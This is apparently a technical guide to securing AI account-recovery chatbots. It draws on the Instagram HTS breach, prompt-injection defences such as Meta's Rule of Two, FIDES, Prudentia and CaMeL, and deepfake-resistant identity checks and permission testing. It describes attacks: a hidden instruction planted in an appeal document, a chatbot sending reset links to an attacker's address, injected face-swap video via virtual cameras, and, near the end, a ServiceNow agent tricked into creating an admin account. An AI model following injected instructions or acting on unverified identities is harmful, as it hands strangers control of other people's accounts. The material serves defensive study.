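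*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) suggests that customer service chatbots ask for the user's credentials before an action or be barred from other users' data for the whole session. Barring access would stop someone from working through many accounts in one recovery conversation, but not from naming somebody else's account at the start. A recovery assistant's own credentials should therefore permit little more than opening a case. The account system can allow further steps once a separate identity check has recorded a pass.

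Fixed checks belong in the account system, where OWASP recommends validating every request, whichever path it took. For example, the system could refuse to remove 2FA in the same support case as a password reset, or refuse any username change for a week after a recovery. Such rules make no exceptions for a convincing story, which protects owners from skilled liars but also means that an honest person with an unusual problem gets the same refusal.

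### Bringing in the existing owner

The remaining limits use channels that the account owner set up before the request. For password resets, The Decoder suggested sending a confirmation to the original email address or a push notification to a device the platform has already verified.

**Notices.** A notice tells the owner about a change without delaying it. It barely inconveniences honest users, though people who receive many alerts stop reading them. It needs to include a way to object to the change. The authentication guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, require services to give clear instructions for what to do if something goes wrong when a new login method is added, and suggest a button that quickly invalidates that method. It is just as important to send the notice promptly. Meta dated its notice to Instagram users 12 June, between 12 and 56 days after the resets it described,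 whereas an automatic message could have gone out within seconds of each reset.

If a hijacker has already replaced the contact details, a notice sent to the current address reaches only the hijacker. Platforms should therefore keep the old details for some time after a change and send notices there too.

**Waiting periods.** A delay gives the owner time to read the notice and object. In an example with invented numbers, 20 of 1,000 requests to add an email address come from thieves. 80% of owners read the notice within a day and 95% within three days, and every owner who reads about a theft in progress stops it.

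| Wait | Thefts that succeed | Days that honest users wait, in total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| 1 day | 4 | 980 |
| 3 days | 1 | 2,940 |

The first day of delay adds about 61 days of waiting across honest users for each theft it prevents, while the next two days add about 653. With these inputs, a short wait gives most of the benefit. A platform can replace the invented figures with measurements of how quickly its own users respond to notices. It can also end the wait early when somebody confirms the request from an existing contact, so that only people without one have to wait. But a hijacker who already controls the account keeps it during the delay unless the platform freezes it.

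Approving a prompt on a phone that is already logged in takes the account owner a few seconds. This check does not help an owner whose phone is lost or broken, and a thief who has the unlocked phone can approve the prompt.

**Human approval.** An employee can consider circumstances that a fixed rule ignores, but the user must wait and the company must pay for the employee's time. Approval by the person in the chat is worthless, because that person may be the thief. Employees also make worse decisions when requests are constant. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, warn of "confirmation fatigue", in which people begin to approve actions without careful thought. A platform should therefore reserve human approval for a few serious actions.

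For the six actions, a cautious company could let the assistant explain rules freely and have links sent to the stored address, up to a daily cap. A new email address would require confirmation from an existing contact or device, or else an identity check followed by a wait. Removing 2FA would require a backup code or human approval. The assistant would have no tool that reads out personal data to someone who has not logged in. It could request a temporary freeze, but a person would decide on permanent removal.

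### Meta's Rule of Two

Seven months before it discovered the Instagram breach, Meta published a design rule that applies directly to recovery assistants. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) starts from the premise that prompt injection is an unsolved weakness in all language models. Until developers can reliably detect it, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

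- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. Meta requires supervision for it, through human approval "or another reliable means of validation".

A recovery assistant that acts on accounts has all three properties. It reads messages from people who have not proved who they are [A], is connected to the account system [B], and sends links or changes settings [C]. Removing [A] is hardly possible, because the assistant exists to serve people the platform cannot yet trust. Without [B], the assistant could explain the process and pass people to an ordinary recovery form, but it could not look at their case.

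Removing [C] is harder for an account recovery assistant than for the public-facing travel assistant in one of Meta's examples. The travel assistant reads the web and the user's private information but needs human confirmation before it books or pays. That private information belongs to the person in the chat, so showing it to them does no harm. In account recovery, the person in the chat may be a stranger, and an ordinary reply can disclose the owner's data. A recovery assistant that can read private data and answer freely therefore already communicates externally, even if it cannot change any settings.

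That leaves supervision or validation. The comparison of email addresses in HTS could have counted as a "reliable means of validation" if it had worked. Meta does not appear to have said whether it applied the rule to HTS. The rule depends on a good check but does not specify one, so a company could nominally follow it and still have the same breach.

The rule also treats all changes alike. Sending a link to the stored address and removing 2FA both count as [C], although removing 2FA is far more dangerous, so the rule cannot replace grading individual actions. Meta calls the rule a supplement to least privilege and lists excessive privileges and agent mistakes among the problems it does not solve.

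### Separating untrusted text from privileged actions

Researchers have built agents in which untrusted text cannot trigger a consequential action. One is Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built mostly at Microsoft. It extends FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

Prudentia would handle the suspended scammer's appeal, with its hidden instruction in an attached document, as follows.

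1. Ordinary software labels the document as untrusted. Anything derived from it receives the same label.
2. The software stores the text in a variable, and the model that plans the work sees only the variable's name.
3. If the planner needs a fact from the document, it can ask a second model, which has no tools, to read the text and extract the answer.
4. The planner can also open the variable and read the text itself. Its whole context then counts as untrusted, and fixed code blocks consequential tool calls unless a human approves them.
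5. Before opening the variable, the planner can instead ask a human to vouch for the text. If an email lists ten harmless tasks, this takes one decision where the blocked calls would have taken ten.

The fixed code is essential. When Costa and colleagues switched off the policy checks, prompt injections worked against every design they tested, including FIDES.

Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. The table shows the share of tasks that Prudentia completed without human approval and the share that a basic agent completed when nothing was blocked.

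| Model | Basic agent, nothing blocked | Prudentia, no approvals | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2% | 42.5% | −29.7 |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 59.1% | −3.4 |
| o4-mini | 70.1% | 59.4% | −10.7 |
| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 72.7% | +0.4 |

With GPT-5, then, the protection did not reduce usefulness by this measure, and Prudentia completed 80.0% of tasks when approvals were unlimited. But with GPT-4o, running a banking task on Prudentia cost about ten times as much as on a simpler agent that used the same labels.

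Other results suggest that the loss has not generally disappeared. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL, a stricter design, on multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In tests of another such design, *SPA* (2026), labelling reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0% and stopped only four attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, out of 949 attempts. But real attackers adapt to what they find, so a low success rate for a benchmark's fixed attacks is weak evidence of how much danger there would be without the protection.

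A company might reduce the loss by giving the sensitive tools to one specialised agent, which *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found can be effective. The handover between agents must then be protected too. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that text one agent had treated as untrusted data could reach the next agent as an instruction, even though each agent was secure by itself. They prevented this by passing instructions and data through separate channels.

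FIDES, Prudentia and CaMeL all assume that the user is trustworthy and that attacks come from documents, emails or web pages. This is a more basic limitation for account recovery, where the user may be an impostor whose requests would count as trusted. These designs could still protect an assistant that reads appeals or incoming payment references.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider dishonest users. For customer service, they suggest, among other designs, an action selector, in which the model can only match a request to an action on a fixed list. In their example, the chatbot refers customers to the settings panel to change a password instead of changing it for them. This design blocks legitimate requests that nobody anticipated, and someone who has lost access to both their phone and their email may well have such a request.

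### Owners who have lost the old address and phone

The main objection to all these limits is that they defeat the assistant's purpose. People with a working mailbox and phone can usually reset a password without help, but those who need an assistant often lack what the limits require. IDPro, an association of digital identity professionals, notes in its account recovery guide that people lose access to accounts when they lose the email address attached to them. One complaint in NAAG's *Policy Letter to Meta on Account Takeover* (2024) came from an owner who could not recover an account because a hacker had changed both the phone number and the email address. Michigan's attorney general received 50 complaints about social media lockouts in 2022 and 185 in 2023, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Joins Bipartisan Coalition Calling on Meta to Protect User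 Accounts* (2024).

These complaints only partly support the objection. The owner in NAAG's letter was locked out because someone else had replaced the contact details. A rule that delayed such changes and sent a warning to the old address might have prevented the lockout. Looser recovery checks would help some owners get back in, but they would also let attackers take over more accounts, whose owners would then need recovery too.

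If the platform keeps previous contact details, it can let the owner of a hacked account recover it through the address on file before the change. This option has to expire, or someone who later obtains an abandoned mailbox could take over an account whose owner had legitimately switched to a new address.

An assistant can also be useful without being able to hand over the account. It can find out what the person still has, such as a logged-in tablet or a forgotten backup code, and guide them to the right recovery method. It can freeze the account and prepare the case for an identity check or an employee. Most of this is faster than with the old ticketing systems, though the decision may still take days.

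The platform can also make account recovery less valuable to thieves. Much of the money in the Instagram breach was in short usernames, so blocking username changes and transfers for some weeks after recovery would have removed much of the incentive. Few honest owners would mind the wait. The block would not protect private messages, which an intruder can read at once, so the platform might hide older messages for the same period.

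Finally, users can register a second address or, as IDPro's guide discusses, a trusted intermediary who can help confirm their identity, but this helps only people who set it up before they need it.

Account recovery still works poorly for some owners. A person who has lost the mailbox, the phone and every known device has no way left to confirm a request, and if nobody can read the old mailbox, silence after a notice is weak evidence that the request is genuine. If the account is also pseudonymous and contains no photographs of its owner, even an identity document may not connect the person to it. When an abusive partner shares the owner's devices and mailbox, every confirmation may reach the partner first. A hijacker who has held an account for a year may have contacts and devices that look more established than the owner's. A small business that sells through its account loses income on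 every day of a waiting period, even a well-chosen one.

For these people, a platform can either accept weaker evidence, which will allow some thefts, or permanently refuse some rightful owners. IDPro's guide lists having no account recovery as an option. A platform that chooses no recovery for some accounts should tell users when they sign up, while they can still add another way back in.

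## Setting and testing the proof of identity

An account owner who cannot confirm a request from an old mailbox or a familiar device has to prove their identity another way. Platforms can ask for several kinds of evidence, but an impostor may be able to supply a version of each, and some honest owners will have none.

### What a locked-out person can show

| Evidence | How an impostor might supply it | Owners who would fail |
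|---|---|---|
| Code sent to the registered email or phone | Break into the mailbox, move the number to another SIM card, or talk the owner into reading out the code | Those who have lost both |
| Approval on a logged-in device | Take the unlocked phone, or share a tablet with the owner | Those whose only device broke |
| Saved recovery code | Find it in stolen files, or get the owner to type it into a fake website | Those who never saved it |
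| Identity document | Forge an image, or use a stolen document | Those without papers or with a pseudonymous account |
| Live selfie | Wear a mask, film a screen, or swap faces by software | Those with no photo for comparison |
| Voice sample | Clone the voice from posted videos | Those who never recorded one |
| Familiar location | Route the connection through the owner's area | Travellers and people who have moved |
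| Personal facts | Read the owner's profile or buy leaked data | Those who forget their answers |

For an ordinary social media account, codes and logged-in devices are usually the best evidence because they connect the person to the account directly. A passport that names its holder as Maria Silva does not show that she opened the account unless the platform recorded her legal name at sign-up.

Location is weak evidence of identity even when nobody fakes it, because everyone else in the account owner's town shares it. A flatmate or former partner may even use the same internet connection. A request from the usual town should therefore not unlock anything by itself. Location is more useful as a warning, since a request from a new continent deserves more scrutiny.

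Personal facts such as a birthday or a first school have a similar weakness, since users publish many of them and data breaches expose others. A chat assistant can make this worse by telling a stranger which answer was wrong, so that they can correct it and try again. The US technical standard, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), requires services to prevent unsuccessful applicants from working out which details were right. It also bans using questions about personal facts to verify identity, though services may still use such questions, and location, as fraud signals.

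### The US standard for account recovery

NIST published the final version of the standard, SP 800-63-4, in July 2025. The White House budget office had told federal agencies in 2019 to follow the 800-63 series (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024, *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*). The standard is voluntary for private companies, including Meta and other consumer platforms, but it gives them a detailed benchmark.

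Its recovery rules depend on how the owner normally logs in and whether the service has ever done identity proofing, which means checking who the person is in real life.

| Account | What recovery requires |
|---|---|
| Password only, identity never checked | One recovery code |
| 2FA, identity never checked | Two recovery codes obtained by different methods, or one code plus a login method that still works |
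| 2FA, identity checked earlier | Either of those options, or a repeat of the identity check |

The user can get a recovery code in three ways. They can save a long random code in advance, receive a short one at a registered address, or have one sent to a trusted contact they named earlier. Under NIST's rules, a short code expires after 24 hours if sent by email and after 10 minutes if sent by text message or phone call. A trusted contact gets an extra 24 hours to pass it on. The service must verify each recovery address before relying on it. The faulty path in Instagram's HTS tool would have broken this rule. The service must also send a notice of every recovery to all the electronic contact addresses stored for that purpose.

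These rules largely exclude passports and selfies for most social media accounts, because the platform never checked the owner's identity and so has no earlier check to repeat. NIST lets services add other methods after a documented risk analysis, but its rule for accounts without an earlier identity check still requires a code. Instagram is therefore more permissive than the standard when it compares a selfie video with posted photographs. Under Reddit's strict approach, according to IDPro, a user who has lost the password, the 2FA devices and the backup codes loses the account permanently.

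### How software checks a document, a face and a voice

A document check usually runs as follows.

1. The app has the person photograph the document during the session, which makes it harder to submit an image edited earlier.
2. Software identifies the type of document and looks for the correct layout, fonts and security features.
3. It compares the printed text with the barcode or machine-readable lines. A forger who changed only the printed name fails at this point.
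4. It looks for signs that the camera is filming a screen or a printout instead of a card.
5. If the document has a chip, the phone may read the holder's details and photograph from it.

The chip is the strongest part of this process. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (Rantahalvari, Silvén and colleagues, 2026) explains that the issuer digitally signs the chip's data, so software can confirm that nobody has altered them. A thief with the genuine passport still passes this check, so a selfie normally follows.

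The software finds the face in the selfie image or video, then crops and straightens it. A liveness check then looks for signs of a real person in front of the camera. A passive check only analyses the selfie, while an active one has the person turn their head, smile or cover an eye. Next, a neural network converts the face into a list of numbers, chosen so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. It does the same with the reference photograph, and the software calculates how similar the two lists are. The person passes if the similarity is above a set threshold and the liveness check succeeds.

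A voice check works in much the same way, with an earlier recording as the reference. It suits few social media users, because they have rarely given the platform a reference recording but may have posted hours of speech that an attacker can use to clone their voice. The standard's authentication volume bans voice comparison, but its identity proofing volume still lists voiceprints among the characteristics a service may compare.

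NIST also warns that biometric characteristics "do not constitute secrets", since anyone can photograph a face. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) describes an attack scenario for selfie checks in which the impostor has a document with the victim's photograph and uses that photograph to generate a moving face. The generated face resembles the reference picture and performs any requested movement, so it targets both the face comparison and the liveness check. On a social network, the attacker may not need the document, because the account owner has posted the reference pictures.

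### Fakes shown to the camera and fakes fed into the data

In a presentation attack, somebody shows a real camera a fake, such as a printed photograph, a tablet playing a video or a mask. The camera films a physical object, so a detector can look for glare, screen pixels or the edge of the paper.

In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's output before it reaches the platform. On a computer, the attacker can do this with a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a webcam. On a phone, the attacker can modify the operating system so that the app receives a video they choose. There is no physical fake, so a detector trained to find paper and screens has nothing to detect. The AI-generated selfie videos that one blog reported in the Instagram case could have arrived by either route.

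Injection works well with real-time face swapping. The attacker sits in front of an ordinary webcam, software replaces their face with the victim's in every frame, and a virtual camera passes the result to the platform. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single public photo and a consumer graphics card are enough. If the platform asks the user to turn left, the attacker turns left and the victim's face turns too. Random instructions therefore stop a recorded video but not a live swap, though an unusual pose may cause visible errors in the swapped face.

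This version of the NIST standard adds rules on forged media for both automated checks and video calls with an employee. Services must look for virtual cameras, device emulators and modified phones. They must also analyse all submitted images and video for signs of manipulation, and test their detection software on known fakes. On video calls, employees must give random cues, such as asking the person to move an object between their face and the camera. NIST only recommends device attestation, in which the device sends digitally signed information about its hardware and software. It acknowledges that spoof detection and live document capture cannot stop every attack of this kind, and it sets no maximum error rate for detecting injection. In Europe, ETSI TS 119 461 goes further by requiring independent testing of injection detection for identity checks by trust services, such as providers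 of electronic signatures.

Rantahalvari and colleagues tested the small movements of a hand-held phone as another source of evidence. They recorded 375 genuine selfie captures by 30 people and simulated attacks in which the movement was missing or did not fit. One method refused 2.37% of genuine captures and accepted 32.0% of the simulated attacks, though it rejected every attack in which the phone lay still. All participants were seated and used the same phone. An attacker who holds a modified phone normally while injecting video would also produce genuine movements. Motion data might add to the other checks but could not replace them.

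### Measuring the errors

The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors' attempts that a system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine users' attempts that it rejects. For the face comparison alone, testers usually use the false match rate and the false non-match rate.

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines separate measures for presentation attacks:

- **APCER**, the attack presentation classification error rate, is the share of attacks of a given type that the detector takes for a live person.
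- **BPCER**, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, is the share of live people that the detector takes for attacks.
- **IAPAR**, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, is the share of attacks that get through the whole system, including the face comparison.

APCER and IAPAR can differ considerably, because a mask that fools the liveness detector may still not look enough like the victim.

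NIST sets these limits for remote identity proofing:

| Error | Limit |
|---|---|
| Face comparison matches the wrong person | 1 in 10,000 |
| Face comparison fails to match the right person | 1 in 100 |
| Presentation attack gets through (IAPAR) | Below 7% |
| Document check accepts a fraudulent document | 10% |
| Document check refuses a genuine document | 10% |
| Biometric errors for any demographic group | No more than 25% above the overall rate |

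The limit of 1 in 10,000 isn't directly comparable with the limits of 7% and 10%, because it applies to people who make no effort to resemble the owner, while the others apply to deliberate fakes. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, has used limits of 15% and 7% for successful presentation attacks at two certification levels. It added deepfake videos to its tests in 2023, according to its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

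Each additional check makes it more likely that an honest applicant will be refused. If a service refused genuine documents and faces at the highest rates NIST allows, 10% and 1% respectively, and the errors were independent, it would refuse 10.9% of honest applicants (1 − 0.90 × 0.99). Any refusals by the liveness check would be additional.

### What independent tests found

The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial products in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). It tested document checks, face comparison and liveness detection separately, and set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure. It published the results without naming the vendors, though some have identified themselves.

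Document checks did worst. The testers used genuine identity documents from Maryland and California, and fraudulent ones supplied with the help of a government forensic laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one of seven products met the thresholds for both false acceptance and false rejection. Another rejected 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones. A third rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of fraudulent ones, so it was more likely to accept a fraudulent document than a genuine one.

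Face comparison did much better. The department tested 16 products with 1,632 volunteers and three phone models, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Five met every goal, and the best, from Paravision, made 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons between different people. However, Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that three products failed to match more than half of genuine users.

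Most of these comparisons paired people at random, so some pairs were easy to tell apart, such as a young woman and an old man. When the testers paired demographically similar people, the median product's false match rate was about 11 times higher, and only seven of the 16 products had an acceptable rate. An impostor can choose a victim who looks similar, or may be the account owner's sibling, so the rate for similar people is more relevant to account recovery.

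The department tested six active and 12 passive liveness detection products. Three of the active products kept accepted attacks within the threshold, but only one of the passive products did, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. The table lists three of the better products alongside a prototype that Firc and colleagues built at Brno University of Technology.

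| System | Attack | Attacks accepted (APCER) | Live people refused (BPCER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIVR passive product 9 | Shown to the camera | 1.7% | Below 0.5% |
| RIVR active product 5 | Shown to the camera | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| RIVR active product 2 | Shown to the camera | 0% | About 6% |
| Brno prototype | Injected face swap | 2.8% | 11.1% |

The RIVR liveness figures cover only presentation attacks, so a product that did well there may still fail against injected video. The Brno test covered injection, using measures borrowed from ISO/IEC 30107-3, which does not cover injection. Six volunteers completed 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks with two free face-swap programs. The prototype accepted two of the attacks and refused four of the genuine sessions. These numbers are too small for precise rates. The researchers also left out sessions in which a participant ran out of time. The prototype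 would have refused those, so in practice it may refuse a larger share of both attackers and honest users.

Firc and colleagues found that the instructions people were given affected how well an existing deepfake detector separated attacks from genuine sessions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 when averaged over a series of requested movements. But asking people to cover part of their face lowered the score against one of the programs, FaceFusion, from 0.910 to 0.840. FaceFusion has a setting that keeps hands in front of the swapped face, which may explain the drop, though the researchers did not test it with the setting off. A platform that chose this instruction because it had exposed older face swaps could have weakened its check.

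Genuine users also do worse outside good test conditions. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive liveness products with 634 volunteers. The vendors had set their products to refuse 1% of live people. The products refused 4% on average in office light with staff guidance, 8% when an app took the picture automatically, and 14% in near darkness. Only one product refused fewer than 3% on every phone and in every condition. Another refused almost nobody in office light, but in low light it refused 66% of people using an iPhone 14 and 4% of those using a Samsung Galaxy S22. These results are directly relevant to a person who loses access to an account late at night and has only a borrowed phone. The study did not test attacks, so it cannot show whether the most lenient products were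 also secure.

Working with the US General Services Administration, Fatima and colleagues measured the whole process. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 3,991 people photographed their identity document and their face on their own phones, once for each of five commercial products. The products wrongly refused 10.5%, 14.3%, 14.6%, 15.8% and 53.1% of them. The best result is close to the 10.9% calculated from NIST's limits, which suggests that a service can refuse about one honest person in ten even if no single component is unusually bad. The study excluded people who gave up partway, some of whom had technical problems. It also gave participants no second try after a refusal, although in real use a second try would let some of them through.

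In the same study, the product with the 15.8% average refusal rate refused Black participants and people with the darkest skin tones more often than chance would explain, at rates above 21.3%. Another product refused Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than average. Two products showed no significant difference between groups, but the test could miss fairly large differences. For the product that refused 10.5% overall, a group's rate could be from 6% to 15% and still count as equitable. NIST's 25% rule, if it applied to the whole process, would limit each group's rate to about 13.1%.

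Age may matter too. Paravision says the department found higher error rates among older users for some active liveness products. Paravision sells a competing passive product, so it has an interest in publicising this. But the finding is plausible, because people must follow instructions within a time limit to pass active checks.

### Moving the threshold

A vendor or platform chooses how similar two faces must be for the software to accept someone, or how suspicious a video must look for it to refuse them. A stricter threshold stops more impostors but also refuses more account owners. In an invented example, a platform receives 1,000,000 recovery requests, of which 10,000 (1%) are fraudulent and 990,000 are genuine.

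| Threshold | Frauds accepted | Owners refused | Takeovers | Owners locked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 6% | 1% | 600 | 9,900 |
| Middle | 2% | 3% | 200 | 29,700 |
| Stricter | 0.5% | 8% | 50 | 79,200 |

At the middle setting, the check locks out nearly 150 owners for each takeover it allows, even though its two error rates are similar (2% and 3%), because genuine requests are much more common than fraudulent ones. About 75% of the people it refuses are rightful owners (29,700 of 39,500). A refusal is therefore poor evidence of fraud, and a platform should not disable an account or penalise a user because of one.

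Moving from the looser to the middle setting locks out about 50 more owners for each takeover it prevents. Moving from the middle to the stricter setting locks out 330 more for each one. The stricter setting may still be worthwhile if most refused owners can get back in the next day by another method, but it does far more harm if refusal is final. The choice also depends on the account, since a thief gains more from a valuable username or a large business page than from an account with a dozen followers.

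A setting may not produce the error rate a platform intended. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that, in an earlier round of the department's tests, most vendors had trouble choosing a threshold that met a target for false matches. The liveness products that Howard and colleagues tested also missed their 1% target on average, even in good light. A platform therefore has to measure both error rates on its own users' phones and in ordinary conditions.

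Repeated attempts also raise the risk of letting in an impostor. One with a 2% chance on each of ten independent tries gets in about 18% of the time. Honest owners benefit less from trying again if the cause of the refusal stays the same, such as an old reference photo or a poor camera. For biometric logins, NIST requires a delay after at most ten consecutive failures, or five if the system lacks adequate spoof detection. A recovery process needs its own limit, which should count attempts against each account as well as from each device, because an attacker can switch devices.

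The share of frauds accepted can also change even if the threshold stays the same. If a tenth of the 10,000 impostors in the example learned a face-swap method that worked half the time, takeovers at the middle setting would rise from 200 to 680. Firc and colleagues advise services to re-evaluate the movements they ask users to make as attack tools change.

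## Testing the permission checks behind the conversation

An identity check protects an account only if the programs behind the conversation act on its result. These programs need their own tests, because a request that the model refuses never reaches them and so doesn't show whether they would block it. A missing check can stay hidden until someone finds wording that gets past the model, or another route to the same program.

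A model can also behave as its makers intended while someone steals an account. Meta traced the Instagram breach to a bug in code separate from the tool, which failed to compare two email addresses. A reviewer reading the chats would have seen users give an address and receive a link, but could not have told whether the address belonged to the account.

Permission checks are easier to test than models in one respect. A model might refuse an attack 99 times and comply on the next try, but ordinary code normally gives the same answer to the same request. One wrong answer therefore proves a fault, and a right answer usually stays right until someone changes the code, its settings or its data.

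### Old functions behind new entry points

Programmers write a function with particular callers in mind. Suppose a website's password reset form asks only for a username, and the function behind it sends the reset link to the email address stored for that account. The company then connects an assistant to the function and adds an email field, so that users can type an address into the chat. The function now receives an address it never had to check before, but the web form still works and all its old tests still pass.

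According to OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet*, most authorisation problems arise when developers add or modify a feature in a later release without working out how it affects permissions, usually because of cost or time.

An AI assistant is one more channel to the accounts that the main login protects. An older OWASP test, now archived, *Testing for Weaker authentication in alternative channel (OTG-AUTHN-010)*, warns that other legitimate channels to the same accounts may have weaknesses even when the main login is sound. A partly Korean copy, *OTG-AUTHN-010 (교체 채널에서 취약한 인증을 위한 테스트)*, advises drawing a grid of the functions that each channel offers. It also covers call centres, since their identity checks may be weaker than the website's.

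### The procedure

1. Write the invariants. An invariant is a statement about a system that must hold in every case, whatever path a request takes. "The assistant handles reset links carefully" is too vague to test. "No reset link goes to an address not already verified for the account" is testable, because a program can compare every link sent with the account record.
2. List every path to each action. Besides the website, the app and the assistant, there may be a screen for support employees, an interface for business partners, old versions of the app and forgotten test accounts. Server logs and the code itself are better sources for this list than product descriptions, which leave out whatever the company has stopped thinking about.
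3. Call every tool directly with the wrong person's details. Testers leave out the model and send the tool call themselves, using the assistant's own credentials. AppSec Labs, a testing firm, asks its clients for an account in every role and at least two accounts with equal privileges but different owners, so that testers can use one to request what belongs to the other.
4. Compare the assistant's path with the ordinary one. OWASP's *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet* requires reset codes to be random, to work only once and to expire. A link that the assistant requests should follow the same rules and trigger the same notices to the owner. Any difference is either a fault or a decision that somebody at the company should be able to explain. This step cannot replace the invariants, because both paths may share the same fault.
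5. Rerun the tests after each change. Changes to the model, the prompt, the tools and the credentials all count. OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness*, an early-stage project that turns known abuses of AI agents into repeatable tests, warns that small changes of this kind can silently bring old failures back.

OWASP's cheat sheet on authorisation testing shows how to automate much of this. The team lists its roles, its services and the roles that may call each service in a file that both people and programs can read. A test program then calls every service in every role and reports an error if a service accepts a caller it should refuse or refuses one it should accept. The second check matters because a recovery tool that refused everybody would still satisfy the invariant.

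The example in the cheat sheet judges each call by the response code the service returns. This is not enough for password resets, because a well-designed reset page shows the same message whether or not the account exists, so that outsiders cannot use it to find accounts. Testers therefore have to check the test mailboxes and the account system's log to see where a reset link went.

### The grid for password resets

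Four things may affect a reset request: who makes it (the owner while logged in, the owner while logged out, or a stranger), where the link would go (an address on file, one just added, or an unknown one), whether the account has 2FA, and the entry point (web, app or assistant). This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 combinations. There were 36 before the assistant was added, and correct results for those would not show whether the 18 new ones work correctly.

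The invariant needs a more precise definition of "verified", because a thief can confirm a code sent to their own mailbox. In the grid below, an address is verified once an existing contact or device has confirmed it, or once an identity check and a waiting period are complete. Until then, it is "just added".

Each cell gives the correct result. A bold "Sent" marks the cells where Meta's letter implies that the system sent a link when it should have refused.

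| Destination and entry point | Owner logged in, 2FA on | Owner logged in, 2FA off | Owner logged out, 2FA on | Owner logged out, 2FA off | Stranger, 2FA on | Stranger, 2FA off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On file, web | Send | Send | Send | Send | Send | Send |
| On file, app | Send | Send | Send | Send | Send | Send |
| On file, assistant | Send | Send | Send | Send | Send | Send |
| Just added, web | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
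| Just added, app | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Just added, assistant | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Unknown, web | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Unknown, app | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Unknown, assistant | Refuse (unclear) | Refuse (unclear) | Refuse (**Sent**) | Refuse (**Sent**) | Refuse (**Sent**) | Refuse (**Sent**) |

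A stranger may trigger a link to the address on file because it arrives in the owner's mailbox.

The correct result of every test is the same for the logged-out owner and the stranger, because the platform cannot yet tell them apart. Both are still worth testing, because some part of the code might relax the address rule for a familiar device. The owner's test should therefore run from a phone the account has used before, and the stranger's from a new one.

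Based on Meta's description, four cells were wrong. Two of these were for accounts with 2FA, which blocked the login after the reset but not the reset itself. By then the owner's old password would have stopped working, leaving the second factor as the only barrier. A tester who checked only whether the stranger got into the account would have marked these two cells as correct. The two cells for logged-in owners are unclear because Meta described HTS as a tool for people who are locked out and did not say whether others could access it.

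Meta's letter also does not settle the "just added" row. It covers addresses "not previously associated with the account", but SecurityWeek reported that the hackers asked the chatbot to link their own address to the account and then reset the password. If that is exactly what happened, the assistant's "just added" cells were wrong as well. The fix Meta promised in June, a comparison with existing account information, would not by itself catch an address added to the account a minute earlier. Testers should try this row before any relaunch.

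Spot checks are a poor substitute for the full grid. Testing ten of the 54 cells at random would have missed all four wrong ones about 43% of the time. A program can run the whole grid in minutes and repeat it with awkward inputs, such as an address that the owner removed last year or two addresses in one field. The faulty path at Meta was open for 45 days. If Meta had run the full grid every night against the live system, with test accounts that could reach HTS, it would probably have found the fault within a day of its appearance.

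### ServiceNow's virtual agent

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use for IT support and other internal services. Employees can message its chatbot, Virtual Agent, from outside programs such as Slack, through an interface that must identify the sender. In October 2025 Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that an outsider who knew an employee's email address could use this interface to act as that employee.

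The weakness came from connections that ServiceNow had added to the old interface so that other companies' AI agents could work with its own. ServiceNow shipped them with the same secret on every customer's system, so anyone who learned the secret could contact the system of any customer where the connections were active. The connections then matched the sender to an account by email address alone, without a password or a second factor.

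If the interface had connected only to the older chatbot, the worst outcome, according to AppOmni, would have been a deceptive message to a human support employee that appeared to come from a colleague. But the interface could also start AI agents, including an example agent that came with the product and could create records anywhere in a customer's system. In a demonstration, Costello posed as an administrator and had the agent create a new account with full administrator rights, which he then logged in to. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but Costello gave it himself in the same conversation, under the same false identity.

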